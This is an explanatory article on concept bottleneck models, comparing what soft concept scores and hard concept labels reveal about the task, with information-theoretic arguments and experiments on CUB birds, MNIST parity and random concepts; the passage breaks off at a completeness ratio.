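# Soft Concept Predictions and Hard Concept Labels in Concept Bottleneck Models: What Information Each Carries

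## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what are soft and hard concepts?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two stages. It first predicts a list of properties that people have names for from an input such as a photograph, then predicts the answer using only that list. For a photograph of a black tern, the first stage might give high scores to "black underparts" and "black wings" and a low score to "red belly". The second stage turns those scores into a species name. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from pixels, without an intermediate list that a birdwatcher could check.

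The list of properties is the bottleneck, since the second stage gets all its information about the photograph from it. People build such models so that they can read the predicted properties as an explanation, and so that they can correct a wrong one and watch the answer change. Both uses depend on the "black wings" score measuring whether the wings are black. But a graded score can carry more information than a yes or no, and the second stage sometimes does better with the model's own graded scores than with the correct yes-or-no answers.

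A concept predictor g maps the input x to predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f maps those concepts to a predicted task label ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training example must include the input x, the concept labels c (usually 0 or 1, supplied by human annotators) and the task label y. After training, the model predicts from x alone.

Before the term "concept bottleneck model" existed, systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals already used named attributes as an intermediate step, but neural networks without a bottleneck soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with a simple method, which resizes one layer of almost any neural network to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept label.

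### Scores, logits and thresholded predictions

For each yes-or-no concept, the concept predictor computes an unbounded number, the logit ℓ. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 becomes about 0.98, and a logit of 8 becomes about 0.9997. Logits and probabilities are both soft scores, and they contain the same information because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit. But a label predictor that adds up weighted inputs can separate logits of 4 and 8 much more easily than probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9997.

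Rounding the probability at 0.5 gives a thresholded prediction. Like a concept label, it is either 0 or 1, but it comes from the model and can be wrong. If the tern's underparts are in shadow and the concept predictor assigns the concept a probability of 0.4, the thresholded prediction is 0 while the concept label is 1.

The literature uses "hard" for both of these and for other setups, so the label predictors in two papers on "hard concepts" may receive different inputs. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) applies the word to predictions thresholded at test time, regardless of what the label predictor was trained on. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), a hard model has binary concepts and two separately trained stages, while "soft" and "logit" models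 are trained jointly on probabilities or logits. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), the hard model's label predictor accepts only zeros and ones, but the model doesn't round its concept predictions. Instead, it averages the label predictor's outputs over the possible concept vectors, weighted by their predicted probability. For a single concept with predicted probability 0.7, the output is 0.7·f(1) + 0.3·f(0), where f is the label predictor.

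### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues set out three training procedures that later work still uses. L_C is the concept loss, which measures how far the predicted concepts are from the concept labels, and L_Y is the corresponding loss for the task label. The sums run over the training examples.

Independent training fits each stage by itself:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

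Here the label predictor learns from concept labels, yet at test time it receives the concept predictor's scores. Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the frozen outputs:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).

Joint training fits both stages at once:

g and f together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count in the training loss. At λ = 0, nothing trains the bottleneck units to match their named concepts, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. For values in between, the label loss also influences the concept scores. For example, lowering the score for "black wings" from 0.97 to 0.90 on photographs of one black-winged species might make that species easier to identify. With the usual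 cross-entropy loss, this change raises the concept loss by about 0.075 per photograph. At λ = 0.01, that adds only 0.00075 to the total loss, so even a tiny reduction in the label loss can outweigh it. The thresholded concept prediction is still correct.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and reruns the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with an animal classifier that assigns 0.9 to "carnivore", 0.9 to "two-legged" and 0.8 to "claws", and predicts "T-Rex". When a person sees that the animal is not two-legged and sets that concept to 0, the prediction changes to "cat".

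A person correcting a concept probability can set it to 0 or 1. Logits are harder to edit because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. These percentiles are arbitrary, which makes it harder to compare how well models that use logits and models that use probabilities respond to correction.

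### The knee and bird experiments of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the three procedures on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, with 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. The task label was a radiologist's grade on a four-step scale, and the ten concepts were features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists had graded separately on each X-ray. Because the concept annotations are themselves graded numbers, the contrast between soft scores and yes-or-no labels does not strictly apply to this task. The second task was identifying which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belonged to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts.

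| Training | Knee grade, root-mean-square error | Bird species, error rate | Bird concepts, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Same network, no concept loss | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 | – |

The margins are two standard deviations over repeated training runs. On the knee task, independent training does worse, but by less than its own margin. On the bird task, independent and sequential training perform equally well, so the label predictor gained nothing from learning from concept scores instead of concept labels. Only joint training reduced the species error, from 24% to 20%.

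That joint model used λ = 0.01 and passed logits to the label predictor. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead, the error rose to 22.4%; they suspected that the sigmoid's squashing makes optimisation harder. The best bottleneck result on the birds came from logits, the rawest form of soft score, produced by a concept predictor trained partly on the label loss. In hindsight, this was an early sign that soft scores could carry useful information besides the concepts. Koh and colleagues instead saw no trade-off between concept accuracy and task accuracy, since the joint model's concept error was, if anything, slightly lower. But concept error depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, so it doesn't measure information carried by the score's distance from 0.5.

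All three procedures feed scores to the label predictor at test time, so the experiment did not compare soft scores with true labels. When a simulated expert intervened by replacing scores with true values, the error generally fell. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced it from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models benefited most, as expected, because their label predictors had learned from true values. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse.

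### The bird dataset and its majority vote

The bird photographs come from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), or CUB, which is now the standard test for concept bottleneck models. Caltech lists 11,788 images of 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of 15 body parts. The attribute labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. One worker might mark a belly as red when another would mark it as rufous.

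Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. Most later work on CUB uses these voted labels.

The vote removes many labelling errors, but it also removes some correct labels. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a minority have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the voted labels train the model to predict black underparts for these birds too. If the model predicts white, it may well get the species wrong. Other voted labels describe body parts that are not visible in the photograph. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a study with human participants, used only photographs showing all the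 relevant body parts, so that participants could check the predictions they were judging.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that voted and per-image labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement must be crowdworkers' mistakes, which the vote corrects. But agreement rises only to about 84% when the count is restricted to judgements that the workers marked as definite, so hesitant guesses explain little of the disagreement.

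This changes the meaning of the 3.4% concept error in the 2020 results. A concept predictor that reproduced the per-image annotations perfectly would match the voted labels only 82% of the time. To reach 96 or 97%, it has to predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible in the image. A voted label for "black wings" records whether the bird belongs to a species whose members mostly have black wings, so a model that recognises the species can predict all 112 labels without detecting the individual attributes in the image.

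### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

Information theory provides a measure of how much a set of scores or labels, c, reveals about the answer, y. Entropy, H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about y in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For 200 equally common species, it is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The conditional entropy H(y | c) is the average uncertainty about y that remains once c is known.

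The mutual information I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c) is the amount by which knowing the concept c reduces uncertainty about the class y. For example, if 200 bird species are equally common, an attribute that every bird of 100 species has and no bird of the other 100 has carries exactly 1 bit of information about the species.

Conditional mutual information measures what one source adds when another is already known. For soft scores on top of concept labels it is

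I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) takes this quantity as its definition of leakage, the usual name for task information in the scores that the concept labels lack. Havasi and colleagues have a neat example. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so the labels for "fur" and "tail" cannot tell them apart. If the concept predictor scores "fur" a little above "tail" for every cat, and a little below it for every dog, then comparing the two scores settles the matter. With cats and dogs equally common, that is 1 bit of leakage.

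Replacing ĉ with the whole input x in the formula gives I(y; x | c), which is all the information in the input about y beyond the concept labels. When it is zero, the concept labels are complete. Shin and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete labels on synthetic data. With half of the relevant concepts hidden, correcting all the remaining ones still left about 13% error, compared with none when no concept was hidden. On real data, correcting every concept brought the error to 0% on CUB but left it at around 29% on SkinCon, a dataset of skin-disease images.

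In CUB, each species has its own vector of majority-voted concept labels, so the labels c determine the species y and H(y | c) = 0. The model's scores therefore can't add any information about y, and leakage measured against the voted labels is zero by definition, however the model produces those scores.

According to the data processing inequality, processing cannot create information. If ĉ is computed from x, then I(y; ĉ) ≤ I(y; x). For instance, rounding both 0.93 and 0.61 to 1 discards the difference between them, and no later step can recover it. Thresholded predictions therefore carry at most as much information about the species as the soft scores, and the soft scores carry at most as much as the photograph. The concept labels come from annotators, not from the concept predictor, so the inequality does not rank them against the scores, and either can be more informative.

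### Three comparisons behind "soft beats hard"

The claim that soft concepts beat hard ones can refer to three different experiments, which need not agree.

Sequential and independent training differ only in whether the label predictor learns from predicted soft scores or from hard labels. At test time, both label predictors receive soft scores from the same kind of concept predictor, so the same information is available to each. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe the independent model's handicap as a mismatch between training and testing, because its label predictor is trained only on zeros and ones but then receives values such as 0.6. If sequential training performs better, its label predictor may have learned to exploit leakage, or just to discount unreliable concepts. In the 2020 bird results, sequential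 training did not perform better.

Another experiment compares soft scores with thresholded predictions from the same model. By the data processing inequality, the thresholded predictions cannot carry more information than the soft scores, but a particular classifier may still be more accurate with them. In one of the models that Saralajew and colleagues built, which computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, a simple linear classifier identified 42.8% of species from the soft scores and 46.0% from the thresholded ones. More often, thresholding lowers accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an extreme case on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the task label. Soft scores gave high accuracy, and thresholding reduced it to about 0.5, the level expected from unrelated concepts.

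The remaining experiment compares soft scores with true concept labels, so it most directly tests whether the scores contain information that the labels lack. Saralajew and colleagues ran it on CUB's original per-image labels, which do not fully identify the species. The best of three classifiers identified 37.5% of species from the true labels, while a linear classifier identified 57.2% from the soft scores of a jointly trained model. Thresholding those scores lowered the figure only to 52.1%, so about three quarters of the 20-point advantage remained. Thresholded predictions can still carry extra information about the species because the model's errors can depend on the species. Eight binary predictions are enough to give each of 200 species a distinct code, and the model makes 112.

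With voted labels, the ranking reverses. The true labels then identify every species, while the soft scores of a joint model trained on them reach 69.0% accuracy. Both cases use the same photographs and 112 concepts, so a comparison of soft scores with true labels on CUB means little unless one knows which labels it used. In the per-image case, a single crowdworker's errors make the true labels less accurate, and some of the model's advantage may come from correcting those errors. Joint training may explain some of the rest, but not all of it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained the concept predictor without any task labels and still got 69% accuracy from its scores on a task where the true concept labels allow only 50%.

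## How can predicted concepts beat the true labels when nobody trained them to?

In sequential training, the concept predictor isn't trained to carry task information, yet Mahinpei and colleagues got 69% accuracy from its scores on a task where the true labels allow only 50%. Their geometric explanation is that the predictor computes a score before rounding it to yes or no, and that score depends on where the input lies.

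### Distance from the decision surface

In most concept predictors, the last step is linear. The network turns the input x into a list of features h(x) and computes a concept's logit as

ℓ = w · h(x) + b,

where w and b are learned weights. The points where ℓ = 0 form the concept's decision surface, which is a line if there are two features and a hyperplane if there are many. The thresholded prediction is "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The signed distance from h(x) to the surface is ℓ/‖w‖, so the logit is that distance multiplied by a constant. Thresholding discards the distance and leaves only the side.

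The distances from two concepts' surfaces locate a point in a plane if the surfaces are at different angles. One distance isn't enough, because every point on a line parallel to the surface is the same distance from it.

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂. Concept A is present when x₁ > 1, and concept B when x₁ + x₂ > 2. The concept predictor has learned the logits ℓ_A = x₁ − 1 and ℓ_B = x₁ + x₂ − 2, so its thresholded predictions are always correct. The task label y is 1 when x₂ > 2.

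| Point (x₁, x₂) | Concept labels A, B | Logits | Probabilities | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 1, 1 | 3, 5 | 0.95, 0.99 | 1 |

A label predictor that receives only concept labels can't tell these points apart, because both have the same labels. But the logits determine the original features, since x₁ = ℓ_A + 1 and x₂ = ℓ_B − ℓ_A + 1. The task rule x₂ > 2 is therefore equivalent to ℓ_B − ℓ_A > 1, which a linear label predictor can learn from examples. The concept predictor needed no training on y because its two logits work as coordinates for the plane, so any rule about the plane can be rewritten in terms of them.

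Even a single soft concept score can carry task information that the true concept label lacks. The artificial data in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* include four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two, but the task label alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top, so the concept label doesn't help predict it. The soft score rises with height and keeps the clusters in order. A three-nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.6% accuracy with the soft scores and 49.5% with the thresholded ones. A linear label predictor would reach about 75% at best because it could not follow the alternation.

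Real networks have hundreds of features, which raises the question of how many concept scores it takes to recover them. *VLG-CBM* (2024) answers it for linear layers with random weights. Take d features and k concepts whose weights come from a normal distribution and receive no training at all. For any linear function of the features, with weight vector v, the best linear function of the k scores has an expected squared error of at most

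λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖v‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With k = d, one can solve for every feature, just as in the example with two concepts and two features. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) likewise finds that a number of random concepts proportional to d keeps linearly separable classes separable.

Fewer than d scores can be enough to recover the features if the features do not vary in all d directions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random scores determine them exactly, even if a one-to-one function squashes each score. The paper's classifier undoes the squashing, solves for the features and applies the original network's last layer, so it makes the same predictions as that network, which uses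 no concepts.

These coordinates describe the network's features, so the information they carry depends on how much of the image each feature covers. If each feature depends on the whole photograph, the score for "red beak" can vary with the wings. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that restricting features to small image patches reduced the species accuracy achievable with concept scores from 72% to 43%.

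### Odd and even digits without fours or fives

The 69% result comes from an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Mahinpei and colleagues took a subset with equal numbers of odd and even digits and no 4s or 5s, and defined two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Both labels are 0 for every image, in training and in testing, so a label predictor that receives them can only guess. They trained the concept predictor, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, on these all-zero labels. They then trained a second network of the same shape to use the two predicted concept probabilities to tell whether a digit was odd or even, and it was right for 69% of test images.

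The concept scores vary from image to image even though the correct concept answer never changes. To find out what the scores vary with, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the images, the direction in pixel space along which the images differ most. Its correlation with the activation was −0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5". The component alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. Both concept scores are thus noisy versions of this component, which happens to separate odd from even digits in this subset. With other digits, the main direction of variation might have little to do with parity, and the scores' advantage over the true labels would probably be smaller.

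*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* repeated the test with 3s and 4s as the missing digits and got 67.3% accuracy from soft scores and 50.5% from thresholded ones. It also ran a version with all ten digits, where the concept labels do help because they determine the parity of every 3 and 4, about a fifth of the images. Guessing on the rest should give about 60% overall. Thresholded predictions reached 59.6%, and soft scores reached 64.2%. If the model using soft scores got every 3 and 4 right, it was correct on about 55% of the other digits, compared with 67% when the training data had no 3s or 4s. Training on real examples of a concept may therefore leave less unrelated information in the concept's score.

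Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, attribute the parity result to domain shift, where a model receives inputs unlike its training data. In their version, the concept predictor trains only on 4s and 5s and is tested on the other digits. They measure leakage as 2·|accuracy − ½|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored about 28%, equivalent to 64% accuracy. Their own model detects unfamiliar images and gives them a random label, which reduced leakage to about 2%. But it did this for about 85% of the test images, which on a balanced test caps the measure at about 15%, whatever information the concept scores contain.

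Domain shift may well explain their version, but it can't explain the original, where 4s and 5s are missing from both the training and the test images, so the test digits are familiar.

### Three concepts in a plane

The concepts in the parity experiment are useless for the task. In another of their experiments, Mahinpei and colleagues used somewhat informative concepts and only two input features, so that they could plot what happens to the data. Each point belongs to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 points per concept. About 60% of the points have a positive task label. The boundary between positive and negative points cuts across the concepts, so knowing a point's concept isn't enough to determine its task label.

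| Input to the label predictor | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Concept predictor's outputs, sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Concept predictor's outputs, linear | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The concept predictor with linear outputs identified the right concept for only 87.0% of test points. If its scores were just a noisy version of the labels, these mistakes should have pulled task accuracy below 74.5%, but accuracy was 21 points above that figure.

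Because the three concepts exclude one another, only two of the three linear outputs are independent, and together they lie on a plane. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted that plane and found the original data in it, only mildly distorted, with the task boundary mostly intact. The label predictor was solving almost the same problem as a classifier trained on the original features. (Where the concepts overlap, some of the variation in the scores may instead be genuine uncertainty about the concept, which is a separate source of advantage.)

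With sigmoid outputs, accuracy fell by 6.4 points. The sigmoid squeezes together points that are far from a decision surface. The plot shows a badly distorted task boundary, which is harder to learn. The data, concepts and task were unchanged, so the drop reflects the choice of output function, not how the concepts relate to the task.

### Random concepts

A concept's score can work as a coordinate even if the concept has no meaning. To show this, Mahinpei and colleagues took MNIST images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, with 500 of each digit for training and 500 for testing, and again asked whether the digit was even. For each concept, they drew a random coefficient between 0 and 1 for each of the 784 pixels and computed the weighted sum of the pixel values. They then picked a random cut-off within the range of sums found in the training images. The concept is "present" in every image whose sum falls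 below the cut-off, so its boundary is a random hyperplane through the data.

One network learned to predict these concepts, and a second learned parity from the first network's soft scores. For comparison, a third learned parity from the yes-or-no values of the same concepts. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores | Difference in points |
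|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% | 14.1 |

A similar network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%. Accuracy with the soft scores moves towards that figure as concepts are added, as one would expect if each new score supplies another coordinate. Accuracy with the hard values also rises, because several hyperplanes divide the space into cells and the hard values identify which cell an input falls in, but it barely rises between 50 and 100 concepts.

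Although random, these concepts are somewhat related to the task. All the coefficients are positive, so each weighted sum partly measures how much ink the digit contains, and a 0 usually contains more ink than a 1. This helps explain why even the hard values do well, but not why the columns differ, since both use the same concepts.

Larger image datasets show similar effects. *VLG-CBM* tested an untrained random concept layer on CUB, with each species using only five concepts on average. The random layer identified 68.9% of birds, while the label-free concept bottleneck model, an established method with named concepts, identified 53.5% under the same limit. With a different underlying network, the named concepts were more accurate, at 31.4% compared with 25.4%. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared bird attributes written by the language model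 GPT-3 with phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random words classified CUB birds as accurately as the GPT-3 attributes. With 64, their accuracy dropped sharply, so the meaning of the concepts mattered more when there were too few scores to reconstruct the features.

### What a perfect concept predictor would do

Mahinpei and colleagues write that soft scores "unavoidably" encode the distribution of the data. This describes the networks they trained, but it isn't true of every possible soft score. The ideal score for a concept is its probability given the input,

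p*(x) = P(c = 1 | x).

If the input determines whether the concept is present, the probability of the concept given the input is exactly 0 or 1 and therefore equals the concept label. A perfect predictor's soft scores would then add no information to the labels, and I(y; ĉ | c) would be zero.

Both MNIST experiments are of this kind. With no 4s or 5s in the data, the ideal scores for "is 4" and "is 5" are 0 for every image, and a constant carries no information. A random hyperplane concept is a fixed function of the pixels, so its ideal score is the hard value itself. A perfect concept predictor would give 50% in the parity experiment, and its soft scores would do no better than the hard values in the hyperplane experiment. The whole surplus in both comes from the difference between the trained network and the ideal one. (A truly ambiguous concept has an ideal score between 0 and 1, and the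 argument doesn't apply to it.)

Trained networks differ from the ideal partly because they are continuous functions. They can't jump from 0 to 1 at a decision surface, so inputs near it get intermediate scores. Far from the surface, scores still vary because the concept loss hardly penalises the variation. For example, if a network predicts probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 for two images without the concept, their cross-entropy losses are also about 0.001 and 0.0001, so further training would barely reduce the loss. But their logits are −6.9 and −9.2, a difference that a label predictor can easily use.

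Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels across images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, so that the labels had no connection to the image or its class. A concept predictor can then do no better than give every image the same score. Two models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor stayed at 1% accuracy, which is chance. The label-free concept bottleneck model, which passes continuous scores, reached 65.3%, almost as high as with the correct concept information. This model rescales each concept score to the same spread before passing it on, which probably magnified small, meaningless variations until the label predictor could use them.

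Soft concept scores can carry extra information about the class even when concept predictions are almost perfectly accurate. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that near-perfect concept accuracy likely limits leakage, but its results on PartImageNet, a dataset of objects with labeled parts, show that the limit can be loose. The dataset's 40 concepts are too few to distinguish its 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concept labels reaches only about 12% class accuracy. A standard model with soft scores reached 71%, with a concept accuracy of 99%. If that model was also trained on the task, it may have learned to encode class information in its scores, so we can't attribute the whole gap to geometry.

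In the two-concept example, multiplying both logits by 100 makes the probabilities for the two points in the table practically 1 and their concept losses practically zero. But the rule ℓ_B − ℓ_A > 100 still gives the correct task label everywhere. In exact arithmetic, the scores keep all their information however large the multiplier is, and lose it only in the limit. In practice, a computer would round these probabilities to exactly 1 and erase the difference between the points, while the logits would preserve it. Whether a more confident concept predictor leaks less therefore depends on what the label predictor receives and how finely it can separate the values.

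### Accuracy from unrelated concepts

A concept's score can predict the task well even if the concept has nothing to do with the task. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement sensors, with "increased tremors" as a concept. Even if the predicted probability of increased tremors is a good predictor of the disease, that doesn't show that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data. In the parity model, the score for "is 4" predicts odd digits even though the dataset contains no 4s. To find out whether tremors are related to the disease, one has to compare the tremor labels with the diagnoses.

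They also see a practical use for the gap between soft and hard accuracy. If soft scores predict the task much better than hard ones, the concept list may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and a domain expert may be able to replace or refine it.

The label predictor's weights can mislead in the same way. In the two-concept example, suppose x₁ and x₂ vary independently. Concept A depends only on x₁ and the task label only on x₂, so A is unrelated to the task. Yet the rule ℓ_B − ℓ_A > 1 gives A a weight of −1 and B a weight of +1. The label predictor uses A's score only to subtract x₁ from B's score, but someone reading the weights as an explanation would conclude that A counts against y = 1 as strongly as B counts for it.

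## When does information theory allow soft scores to beat the labels?

Soft scores can beat the true concept labels only if they contain information about the task that the labels lack, and enough of it to outweigh the task information that only the labels contain. The chain rule for mutual information makes this comparison exact.

According to the chain rule, what two sources together reveal about y is what one reveals plus what the other adds. The order doesn't matter, so

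I(y; c, ĉ) = I(y; c) + I(y; ĉ | c) = I(y; ĉ) + I(y; c | ĉ).

Rearranging gives

I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ).

The left side is the scores' advantage over the labels, and the right side is the leakage minus the label information that the scores have lost. The scores are therefore more informative than the labels exactly when the leakage exceeds that loss. In the digit-parity experiment, the labels for "is 4" and "is 5" never varied, so they carried no information for the scores to lose, and all the information the scores carried about parity was leakage.

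Usually both quantities matter. Suppose there are four equally common bird species, one for each combination of belly colour (white or yellow) and beak shape (straight or curved). Identifying the species takes 2 bits. Every photograph shows the beak, but only half show the belly, so a photograph reveals 1.5 bits on average. Suppose also that the concept scores carry everything the photograph reveals, whichever concepts they are named after.

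| Labelled concepts | Bits from labels | Bits from scores | Scores add | Scores lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly colour | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Beak shape | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores are the same in every row. They carry half a bit more information than the labels when the list is missing one concept, and half a bit less when it contains both.

Some papers use "leakage" for the net advantage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the model's task accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. This measure can miss information that the scores add. If no photograph showed the belly and belly colour were the only labelled concept, the scores would add 1 bit and lose 1 bit. Labels and scores would each narrow four species down to two,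 giving 50% accuracy, so the measure would be zero.

### The limit on what scores can add

Because the concept predictor computes ĉ from x, anyone who knows x can work out ĉ. The chain rule then splits the input's extra information into a part that the scores carry and a part that they leave behind:

I(y; x | c) = I(y; ĉ | c) + I(y; x | ĉ, c).

Neither part can be negative, so

I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ I(y; x | c).

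Leakage can't exceed the information the input adds about the task beyond the concept labels. If the labels are complete, this limit is zero, and the soft scores' advantage over the labels is −I(y; c | ĉ), which is never positive.

The same holds for accuracy. An ideal label predictor uses the true probability of each task label given its input. When the concept labels are complete, adding the soft scores to them doesn't change those probabilities, so it doesn't improve the best guess. The scores alone can't do better than the scores and labels together, so they can't beat the labels either. Park runs a related test on datasets with complete labels, replacing the model's concept predictions with the true values. A drop in accuracy suggests that the label predictor was relying on something other than the concepts.

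Completeness limits only how soft scores compare with the true labels, so they can still beat the model's own thresholded predictions. Thresholding may discard useful information about an uncertain concept. Havasi and colleagues treat the bird dataset's concept set as complete, yet they attribute the high accuracy of soft models on it partly to leakage. Their best soft model reached 82.7% accuracy, and their basic hard model reached 79.5%. With complete labels, I(y; ĉ | c) is zero, so this gap can't be leakage in that sense and instead comes from the difference between two ways of passing on imperfect predictions.

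There is another limit, which depends on the scores:

I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ I(x; ĉ | c).

The right-hand side is everything the scores reveal about the input beyond what the concept labels reveal, whether or not it matters for the task. Standard training doesn't control this quantity, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other things. In the worst case, a single unit could predict its concept perfectly and still encode the whole input, for example by putting every score on the correct side of 0.5 and storing the photograph in the later decimal places. If the concept labels are complete, even this unit would give an ideal label predictor no advantage over the concept labels.

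*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses the limit I(y; x | c) to argue for leakage. Complete concept lists are rare, because annotation is expensive and it's hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. Generating the lists with language models doesn't solve this, since concept models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the labels lack information that the task needs, a model can only get it from the input by some route other than the labelled concepts, so an accurate model must leak.

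This follows if the list of concepts is fixed and accuracy is the priority, but the extra information doesn't have to be in the scores of the named concepts. Extra bottleneck units that aren't tied to any named concept form a side channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga also counts as leakage. A model could reach the same accuracy by putting all the missing information there. Another option is to extend the concept list. In a clothing dataset used by Kalampalikis and colleagues, the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so even a perfect label doesn't distinguish them. A concept for sleeve length might separate some of them.

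### What the photograph hides

By the data processing inequality, the scores carry no more information about the species than the photograph does. The same would hold for the concept labels if annotators used no information about the species beyond the photograph. But labels often have other sources. For example, a majority vote within a species gives a bird a belly colour even if its belly is out of view, and taking that vote requires knowing the species, which the photograph may not reveal. The labels can then be more informative than the photograph, in which case no concept predictor's scores can be as informative as the labels.

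Something similar happens in the artificial data of *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws each concept label with a weighted coin toss whose probability depends on some of the input features, and the task label depends partly on the outcome. No function of the input can recover that outcome, so the labels always contain something that the scores lack. The scores also carry information about other input features that affect the task label but not the concept labels. Whether the scores or the labels are more informative depends on how much information each has that the other lacks.

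Havasi and colleagues give a realistic example from hospital records. The task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs (severe hypotension adds three, mild fever one). The 22 concepts are such abnormalities, and the concept set is complete. Yet none of their seven models predicted the score from the records with more than 48.5% accuracy. Either the records contain much less information about the score than the concept labels do, or the models failed to extract it.

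CUB's voted labels are certain to win or tie. They determine the species, so the scores add nothing and the balance becomes

I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c) = −H(y | ĉ).

Scores that identified every species would tie with the labels. Any remaining uncertainty puts them behind.

A hidden belly need not make the scores less informative if the rest of the photograph identifies the species. Saralajew and colleagues found signs that models use such substitutes. They tested a model that scores concepts from small image patches, checking whether the patch with the strongest response was near the right body part. With voted labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With the original per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, so under voted labels it also predicts the colour of the belly.

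Hidden attributes also complicate interventions. If a person corrected the belly colour of a bird whose belly is out of view, the model would receive a fact that can't be learned from the photograph. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting a bird concept only if the dataset marks it as visible in that image.

### A score for completeness

Havasi and colleagues measure how close a concept list comes to completeness with the ratio

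C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

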